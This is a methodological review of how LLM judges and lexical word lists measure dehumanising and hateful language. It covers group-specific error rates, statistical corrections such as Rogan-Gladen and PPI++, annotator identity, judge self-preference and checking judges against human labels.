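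All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95% on HateCheck overall, but two of them missed a much larger share of hateful statements about women than about other groups. Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or roughly 10%, which was 8.3 percentage points more than its average for the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and 0.6 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the last of which was not significantly different from zero.

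Wang and Song also compared the models' explanations. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates they examined for Hy4.

Changing the group named in a template can also change what the sentence implies. In another template, "I really am just going to murder that woman", the target is described in a way English speakers often use for an individual without implying that her sex matters, while "that trans person" draws attention to the characteristic. A model could reasonably classify only the second version as an attack on a group. This doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which refers to women in general.

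When the models were given a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants, raising their excess from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because it doesn't mention immigration status and Hy4 treated the list as complete. A rubric that lists some groups can therefore make a judge less sensitive to hate against groups it omits.

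False alarms depended much less on the group's name. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the rate for Black people was only 3.6 points higher. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use about themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. False alarms about gay people also came largely from reclaimed slurs and from harmless words that look like slurs.

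*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that eight open models were poor at detecting hate against women. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.57 for women, hardly better than guessing, and 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. However, the posts about each group were different, so those about women may have been harder to classify. Group results may also not carry over to new kinds of text. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors' performance on a single group can differ between posts written by people and posts generated by language models.

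Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested many more groups, inserting 125 group names into the same 7,668 hateful sentences, which were built from phrases that express dehumanisation or hostility. They scored the sentences from 0 to 1 with seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The table shows some of the averages across systems.

| Type of group | Average hate score |
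|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.79 |
| Gender | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.74 |
| Disability | 0.72 |
| Migration | 0.69 |
| Class | 0.58 |
| Education | 0.56 |
| Interest group | 0.50 |

The list of names includes slurs, which probably raise some of these averages. Scores for particular groups also varied between systems. For sentences about "woke people", they ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's.

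Lower scores for interest groups are defensible in a measure of hate speech, which many definitions restrict to protected characteristics such as race and religion. They would be errors in a measure of dehumanisation, because calling animal rights activists vermin describes them as less than human whether or not the law protects them. A judge that treats dehumanisation as a type of hate speech may underestimate it for prisoners, political parties and other unprotected groups. Neither of these tests used a rubric for dehumanisation, so it is unclear whether judges make this mistake.

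A group's name can also raise the score of a positive sentence. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan. Across all seven systems, positive sentences that used the most severe slur for Black people averaged 0.62. For the sentences with the slur, the high score may be right, since a sentence like "All [slur] are great people" is still abusive in most contexts.

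### Group bias in word lists

A word list that contains no group names will pass any test that swaps one group's name for another, because the swap can't change the score. This is an advantage over model judges. But it doesn't make the scores fair, because writers use different words about different groups for reasons unrelated to contempt.

Mendelsohn and colleagues removed only the names of the groups they were studying. This only partly solves the problem when a text mentions several groups. If the word list had a rating for "immigrants", that rating would still count towards the score of an article about gay immigrants.

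*New York Times* paragraphs about LGBTQ people were significantly more negative than paragraphs that mentioned Americans, even with the group names excluded. Some of this gap may reflect hostility, but some probably comes from topics such as AIDS, whose vocabulary has low valence even when the journalist is sympathetic.

The topic can easily produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that articles about war have an average valence of 0.40 and other articles have an average of 0.60. If 80% of a newspaper's articles about Syrians concern war, compared with 5% of its articles about Norwegians, the averages will be

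Syrians: 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.44

Norwegians: 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.59.

The newspaper appears to evaluate Syrians much more negatively, even though the example assumes that it describes both peoples in the same way within each topic. Writing about illness has the same effect on scores for disabled people or hospital patients. A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing articles on the same topic, or by following one group over time if the mix of topics stays the same.

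Word vectors also produce errors that depend on the group described. They fail a swapped-name test because each group name has its own vector. If a newspaper often reports on rats in the tents of refugee camps, the vector for "refugees" may move closer to the one for "rats", even if no one has compared refugees to rats.

Lexical measures can make a group's own members look hostile to it when they use reclaimed slurs or dialect. A word list that marks a slur as negative gives it the same rating whether a bigot uses it or a gay man uses it affectionately about his friends. "Bad" can be praise in African American English, but a list has only one rating for it. The parser that finds the subjects of verbs may also make more errors on dialects unlike its training text. Since people often write about their own communities, these errors can raise the dehumanisation score for the group described as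 well as for the writer.

Model judges should handle such cases better because they can use context, but Wang and Song's results for reclaimed slurs show that they still make some of the same errors. Wang and Song also cite earlier studies in which trained classifiers flagged African American English too often.

### Correcting the shares

If a researcher knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity for a group, she can work backwards from the share it flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

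true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example at the start of this section, this gives 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5% for group A and 0.0325 / 0.65 = 5% for group B, as it should.

The formula needs separate error rates for each group. If the researcher pooled the groups and used a specificity of 90% for both, she would get −1.8% for A and 11.8% for B. The false gap would grow from 9.5 to 13.6 percentage points, so the correction would make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, especially when the judge is poor. He compared the accuracy of two language models on exam questions, rather than portrayals of two groups, but the mathematics is the same. In one of his cases, using shared error rates led to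 a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

To get each group's error rates, people have to label texts about that group and compare their labels with the judge's. These texts should resemble the ones the researcher wants to measure. In the election study by Gerard and colleagues, Qwen3-14B had a specificity of 82% on a test set full of difficult cases, but it flagged only 0.5% of all posts. Putting those numbers into the formula gives an impossible true share of about −24%.

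Very small samples can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge of film and product recommendations. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

Even a labelled sample of reasonable size may be too small to correct the judge's errors precisely. If people label 200 random texts about group B, about 10 will be dehumanising. The corrected share would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the judge had classified millions of texts. Counting the dehumanising texts among the 200, without using the judge, would give a margin of only 3 points. The correction is better if the judge is accurate enough. With a specificity of 99%, for example, its margin would be slightly over 2 points.

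Fiedler also tests a method called PPI++, which combines the two approaches:

estimate = share in labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in all texts − share flagged in labelled sample).

The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The method requires a separate random sample for each group, but it performed much better than the older formula in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was poor. It seems the safer choice for comparing groups.

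### Whose labels to use

All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct, but the labels also depend on who provides them. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work showing that people rate comments differently when they identify with the group targeted. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) traces much of the disagreement about hate speech to annotators' beliefs, backgrounds and identities.

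If members of a group consider 8% of the texts about them dehumanising and outsiders consider only 5% dehumanising, the corrected share will be near 8% or 5% depending on whom the researcher hired to label the texts. Members may recognise insults that outsiders miss, but they may also read hostility into ambiguous remarks, so neither figure is necessarily right. A study that compares groups should at least report who labelled the texts about each one. If members label the texts about one group and outsiders label the texts about another, the comparison will mix differences in the texts with differences between annotators.

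Some researchers have tried to compensate for the shortage of annotators by giving a model a persona, such as "you are a Muslim woman". In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini were generally more accurate at detecting hate when their persona belonged to the targeted group. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* found that even personality types, which have no obvious connection to the target, changed the models' labels.

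A persona that improves accuracy could be useful, but it doesn't replace members of the group. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) found that the personas it gave Llama 2, a 2023 model, did not correspond directly to individual human annotators, and that the model's labels reflected more general views. If researchers used such labels to correct a judge, they would be estimating how often a model given the persona of a Muslim woman labels text as dehumanising, which may differ from how often Muslim women would.

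## Whether a model judge is opaque and self-referential

A judge can match human labels well and still look like a poor scientific instrument. Nobody can say exactly why it gave a particular score, and the judge, the test set and sometimes the text itself may all owe something to similar models. This objection combines four claims:

- Nobody can trace a judge's score to its cause, or reproduce the score once a company has changed the model.
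- Models agree with each other because of similar training rather than accuracy.
- Models help to build the tests on which researchers score them.
- When a language model wrote the text, a judge may favour its own family of models or share that family's blind spots.

### Explanations and causes

A model judge's explanation of a label doesn't necessarily describe what produced the label. In the prompts of Saffari and colleagues, the model writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the label. The explanation may still describe the considerations that did, or it may be plausible but wrong because the label depended on something else, such as the presence of a slur.

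Asking a model for an explanation can also change its labels, so a researcher who does this to understand the model is studying slightly different behaviour. With the strict cut-off, the request raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about 3 percentage points on both test sets and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 3 to 4 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose by about 1 point on one set and fell by about 2 on the other.

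Explanations can still expose mistakes. The first version of the study by Saffari and colleagues, from early 2024, includes an example in which a Twitter user describes how a group of men humiliated a Muslim man until he killed himself, and complains that the media won't care. GPT-3.5 labelled the tweet as blatant dehumanisation of the victim, with the explanation that his attackers had disregarded his life. But the user was protesting against the attack. A reader can see from the explanation what is probably wrong with the label, whether or not the explanation gives the label's true cause.

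Researchers have to change the input to find out what caused a label. If a judge's explanation attributes a flag to the word "vermin", a researcher can replace the word with "people" and run the judge again. If the judge still flags the post, "vermin" was not essential. Mamaev and colleagues similarly changed the rubric's definition of protest. All three models relabelled a picket and cited the new clause, which is fairly good evidence that their explanations were accurate in this case.

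Word lists make it much easier to trace a score to the words behind it, but a traceable score can still be wrong. Engelmann and colleagues read a random sample of their keyword baseline's flags and found cases they could tie directly to specific words, yet most of the baseline's flags on their labelled passages were mistakes.

### Models that change or disappear

Researchers who depend on a company's model can lose access to it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the Perspective API, will close this free online service for scoring text toxicity on 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Assenmacher and colleagues included Perspective among their 14 detectors, so nobody will be able to rerun that part of their comparison after the service closes.

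The service's scores had already become hard to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Anyone who compared old scores with new ones would have seen a large improvement that came entirely from changes to the scoring model.

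A company can change or withdraw a prompted judge, just as it can Perspective, which is a trained classifier. Researchers can avoid silent changes by using a dated version of a model, as Saffari and colleagues did, but they can't prevent a withdrawal. Grok 4.1 became unavailable during Sachdeva and Boudol's study, before they asked the models each survey question separately, so they have those results for only eight of their nine models.

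Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, largely solve the problem. But naming the model isn't enough if another company runs it. Sachdeva and Boudol sent the same 70 comments to the open model Kimi K2.5 through two services. The model refused to rate five of them through its developer's service and none through the other. Such refusals could bias a study of dehumanisation, since a model is presumably most likely to refuse the worst comments.

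### What agreement among models shows

On the Measuring Hate Speech survey, models agreed with each other about dehumanisation more than people did. This agreement would be encouraging if the models made independent mistakes. When five judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors, even though they then agree perfectly.

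On the dehumanisation question, the average model had a kappa of 0.728 with the median human answer. If two models had nothing in common except what each shares with that median, a rough estimate of their agreement with each other would be 0.728 × 0.728, or 0.53. Sachdeva and Boudol report an alpha of 0.723 among the models, so the models seem to have a good deal in common beyond what they share with the median human answer.

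The same calculation shows no sign of this for violence, where the predicted figure is 0.76 and the actual one is 0.758. For the general hate speech question, the actual figure of 0.861 is far above the predicted 0.49. These comparisons are approximate, partly because kappa also counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently more severe than another. But if all the models differ from people in severity in the same direction, they share that difference with each other and not with people.

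This supports the claim that agreement among models is poor evidence of accuracy, at least for dehumanisation. It doesn't show that the models are wrong when they agree with each other but not with people. They may have learned the same prejudices from similar training text, or their more literal reading of the question may be the better one. Human labels based on a clearer definition could distinguish these possibilities, but adding more models could not.

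### Tests that models helped to build

Mendelsohn and Budak used GPT-4-Turbo's own scores to help choose the tweets on which they tested it. For each concept, they took 40 tweets with a score of zero and 160 from four higher bands, out of 20,000 the model had scored.

The human labels make it possible to check GPT-4-Turbo's judgments without relying on the model itself. If it reports a vermin metaphor where there is none, the crowd-workers can say so. But they see few of the tweets in which the model found no metaphor, so their labels would reveal few of the metaphors it missed.

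An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model finds a vermin metaphor in 1,000 of the 20,000 tweets and is correct in 500 of them. It misses a metaphor in 380 (2%) of the other 19,000, so its true sensitivity is 500 out of 880, or 57%. The test set would contain about 80 of the metaphors it found and, on average, fewer than one of those it missed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 99%. Its specificity would appear to be about 33% instead of 97%, because false alarms are overrepresented in the test set.

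Researchers can correct the average by weighting the tweets. In the example, each of the 40 zero-score tweets stands for 475 tweets and each of the others for about 6. The weighted average would be very imprecise, because a single missed metaphor among the 40 would count as 475. A better solution is to have people label many more of the tweets in which the model found nothing. This would also be fairer to other methods, because the current sample includes few tweets where another detector could catch metaphors that GPT-4-Turbo misses.

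Assenmacher and colleagues relied on a model much less. Llama 3.1 wrote example sentences that they used to search for real posts, but those sentences were not included in the test, and this was only one of their search methods. The table shows the share of candidate posts from each method that the annotators judged dehumanising.

| Kind of dehumanisation | Questionnaire templates | Llama's sentences | Earlier datasets |
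|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit animalistic | 54% | 21% | 16% |
| Explicit mechanistic | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Implicit animalistic | 75% | 54% | not used |
| Implicit mechanistic | 40% | 65% | not used |

The annotators rejected most of the explicit candidates that Llama's sentences turned up, so they were not just approving the model's choices. The risk of missing posts is greatest for implicit mechanistic dehumanisation, where Llama's sentences worked best. The collection may lack posts that portray people as cold or interchangeable in ways that neither Llama nor the psychologists thought of, and further labelling would not recover them.

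There is little sign that this gave Llama an advantage. Without examples, it did worse than GPT-4.1, and after fine-tuning, it did only slightly better than the much smaller HateBERT.

### Training on a judge's labels

Evaluation becomes circular when a model supplies the labels as well as the texts. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers trained other systems on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to grade them. If a system had copied Perspective's mistakes, Perspective would score those mistakes as correct. Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human labels of incivility in tweets by members of Congress and found that its F1 was at most 0.33 at any cut-off.

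In the early version of their study, Saffari and colleagues collected a million tweets related to Muslims and had GPT-3.5 judge 20,000 of them for dehumanisation. It labelled 1,208 as blatant dehumanisation. They then trained four smaller models on either 400 or 2,000 of the labelled tweets, half of them dehumanising. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy and the best accuracy of any smaller model on test sets with human labels.

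| Test set | GPT-3.5 | Best smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation of Muslims | 79% | 72% |
| Dehumanisation and a random mix of other posts | 75% | 67% |
| Dehumanisation and other hate | 69% | 61% |

These models are all long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the experiment shows how misleading a judge's own labels can be as a test. RoBERTa-large scored 80% on the development set, which presumably carried GPT-3.5's labels, and 61% on the hardest set. Some of the gap must come from the harder material, since the training tweets mostly concerned one group and probably included many harmless ones. The rest comes from RoBERTa-large matching GPT-3.5's labels where they differ from people's. If the tweet protesting against the attack on a Muslim man was among the 1,000 dehumanising examples in the larger training set, the smaller models learned from that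 error too.

However, imperfect labels don't always produce a worse model. According to Assenmacher and colleagues, Engelmann and colleagues trained their classifier on keyword-based labels. When tested against human labels, it did much better than their keyword baseline. A trained model can average out random errors in its training labels, but it tends to copy systematic ones. Researchers can find out which has happened only by testing the model against human labels.

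### Judging text that models wrote

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing higher than it deserves. It can't affect tests on posts written before chatbots were common, and nearly all tests of dehumanisation so far have used such posts. It matters for studies of whether chatbots dehumanise people, and increasingly for studies of current social media, where language models write some posts.

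Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measures for confusing self-preference with answer quality. It proposes subtracting a "gold" judgement, which stands in for the answer's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that allows for general differences between judges. It finds that judges favour both their own answers and those of other models in the same family.

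In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated quality from favouritism in a different way. They had each of four open-weight model families judge answers from all four, two at a time and in both orders. This gave 9,312 judgements on 194 everyday chat prompts. An answer scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

A judge's bias towards its own model family can be missed if its scores for that family are compared only with its scores for other families. For example, the judge from Yi, the weakest family, gave Yi's answers an average of 0.497 and the other families' answers 0.501, but the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421. The Yi judge therefore scored Yi's answers 7.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did. The corresponding figures were 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. The effect did not shrink when the researchers took account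 of which answers people preferred.

Much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family may come from familiarity. Judges typically gave each token in their own family's answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Allowing for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61% but didn't eliminate it. The researchers don't claim that familiarity caused the preference.

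All three studies concern the general quality of answers rather than dehumanisation, so they don't show how a judge would treat dehumanising text from its own model family. The models that Awuni and colleagues tested also date from 2024. A judge that favours familiar wording might be more likely to miss problems in it, but a yes-or-no question about dehumanisation leaves less room for stylistic preference than a choice between two essays. However, Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured text from their own family when following a rubric, a method closer to how researchers measure dehumanisation.

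Shared blind spots are probably the more serious worry. Suppose a chatbot would write 100 dehumanising sentences, but recognises and rewrites 90 of them. The same model, used as a judge, would catch none of the remaining 10, even though it catches 90% of dehumanising sentences written by people. A judge that was no better overall but made unrelated errors would catch about nine of them. Real models won't be this extreme, but a judge's accuracy on human posts may still greatly overstate its accuracy on output from its own model family.

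### Conversations with chatbots

A conversation has two writers, so a judge needs instructions on whose words to score. If a user asks for a villain's speech and the chatbot makes the villain call his enemies rats, the reply contains dehumanising language but doesn't endorse it. A chatbot may also repeat a user's insult to object to it. Rubrics written for social media posts cover this kind of quotation but don't really cover fiction written on request.

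Leto, Vásquez and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT*, avoided the problem by studying only the users' messages. They started with a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and kept the English ones that OpenAI's moderation system had marked as sexual. Removing the chatbot's replies left about 38,000 messages.

They used the lexical framework of Mendelsohn and colleagues rather than a model judge. They used word vectors to measure how close group names were to words for vermin, moral disgust and objects. The neutral comparison words were "person", "people", "individual" and "individuals". They replaced the list of valence ratings with SiEBERT, a language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative.

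LGBTQ+ terms were on average farther from vermin and object words than the neutral terms were, which suggests less dehumanisation. But terms for transgender people and lesbians were closer to moral disgust than the neutral terms were, and they appeared in more negative sentences than terms for other groups did. "Homosexual" was more closely associated with vermin and disgust than most other LGBTQ+ terms, much as it stood out in the *New York Times*.

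The measure of objectification is hard to trust. Its list of object words includes "it", "this" and "that", so an innocent phrase like "this person" pulls the neutral terms towards objects. The disgust measure is also doubtful, because a word like "obscene" may be praise in erotica. Leto and colleagues do not report comparing the scores with human ratings, but they did assess a few messages themselves. They judged one request for a story about a lesbian couple performing for straight men to be dehumanising, although the only word in it from any of the three lists is "that".

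The study therefore gives weak evidence about how users portray these groups, and no evidence about whether chatbots dehumanise them. To measure whether chatbots do, researchers would need to score the chatbots' replies and have people label a sample.

### Word lists are only partly transparent

Defenders of model judges can reply that lexical measures are partly opaque too, because they rely on survey ratings or on values learned from data. A researcher can see that "dirty" has a low valence rating, but not why the crd-workers rated it that way or whether other raters would agree. No one can say what each number in a word vector means. Mendelsohn and Budak's sentence vectors and Leto and colleagues' sentiment score each come from a small language model.

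This reply is right about vectors but less convincing about plain lists, which at least show how much each word contributed to a score.

The stronger reply is that an instrument can be opaque and still be reliable, if people have checked it on cases like those it will be used for. Doctors rely on digital thermometers, though few could explain how the chip works. A model judge has to be checked against human labels it was not trained on. The collection of Vidgen and colleagues and Measuring Hate Speech have both been public for years, so later models may have been trained on them. Claude had evidently not just memorised the Vidgen collection, since its accuracy on the harder test set depended heavily on the prompt and the cut-off, but newly collected labels would still be much safer.

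### Anchoring a judge to people

Researchers can combine several remedies that reintroduce human judgement. One is to place the judge on the human scale of hatefulness, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, and then use the judge's estimated severity to correct its ratings of new comments.

If a judge has a severity of −0.5 and its uncorrected answers put a new comment's hatefulness at 1.8, the corrected figure is 1.3. A researcher measuring dehumanisation should also estimate the judge's severity on the dehumanisation question in particular. Anchoring removes a consistent tendency to flag too much or too little, but it won't correct errors such as misread sarcasm. Anchoring also has to be repeated whenever the model or the prompt changes.

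### Fixed models and mixed panels

Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers. A researcher should save a copy of the weights and run them on her own computer, or at least record which company ran them. If only a hosted model is good enough, she can publish every label it gave. Hartmann and colleagues did this for Perspective, releasing its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can use an archive like this to check old results, but not to score new texts.

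When the texts come from language models, the researcher can use judges from several families and leave out any judge related to the model that wrote the text. She should keep each judge's labels separate so that readers can see whether the result depends on one family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A mixed panel reduces favouritism but helps less with blind spots that all the families share.

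### Checking the words behind a label

A researcher can ask a judge to highlight the dehumanising words in a post and the words for the target, then compare its highlights with those of Assenmacher and colleagues' annotators. A judge that flags "My uncle says refugees are rats. The real rats are the bankers" for the right reason should highlight the second sentence and identify the bankers as the target. The researcher can then replace the highlighted words with neutral ones and run the judge again to see whether they affected its verdict. This works best for explicit comparisons, and less well for posts such as "Swap them out with a dozen others, and no one would notice", where the dehumanising meaning comes from the whole sentence.

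She can also run a lexical score on the same posts and have people read the ones where the two methods disagree. A high lexical score with a negative label may mean that the word list wrongly counted a quotation or that the judge missed a metaphor. The lexical score must be reasonably accurate, or people will have far too much to read. The vermin detector of Saffari and colleagues, for example, would probably disagree with Claude on nearly half of the posts in their mixed set. People should also read a random sample of the posts where the methods agree, since both may be wrong.

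### Combining model and human labels

PPI++, the method that Fiedler tested for combining a judge's labels with a small human-labelled sample, would also suit chatbot replies. Suppose that a judge flags 12% of 100,000 replies. People label 500 random replies and call 6% of them dehumanising, while the judge flags 13% of the same 500. The sample evidently contains slightly more replies of the kind the judge flags than the whole collection does, so with λ set to 1 the method lowers the human figure by the same amount:

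6% + (12% − 13%) = 5%.

The judge's own figure of 12% is more than twice as high. The method works even if nobody knows why the judge flags too much, or if the judge favours its own model family, because the human labels set the level of the estimate. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The estimate applies only to the collection as a whole. A moderator who has to decide about one reply gets no help from it.
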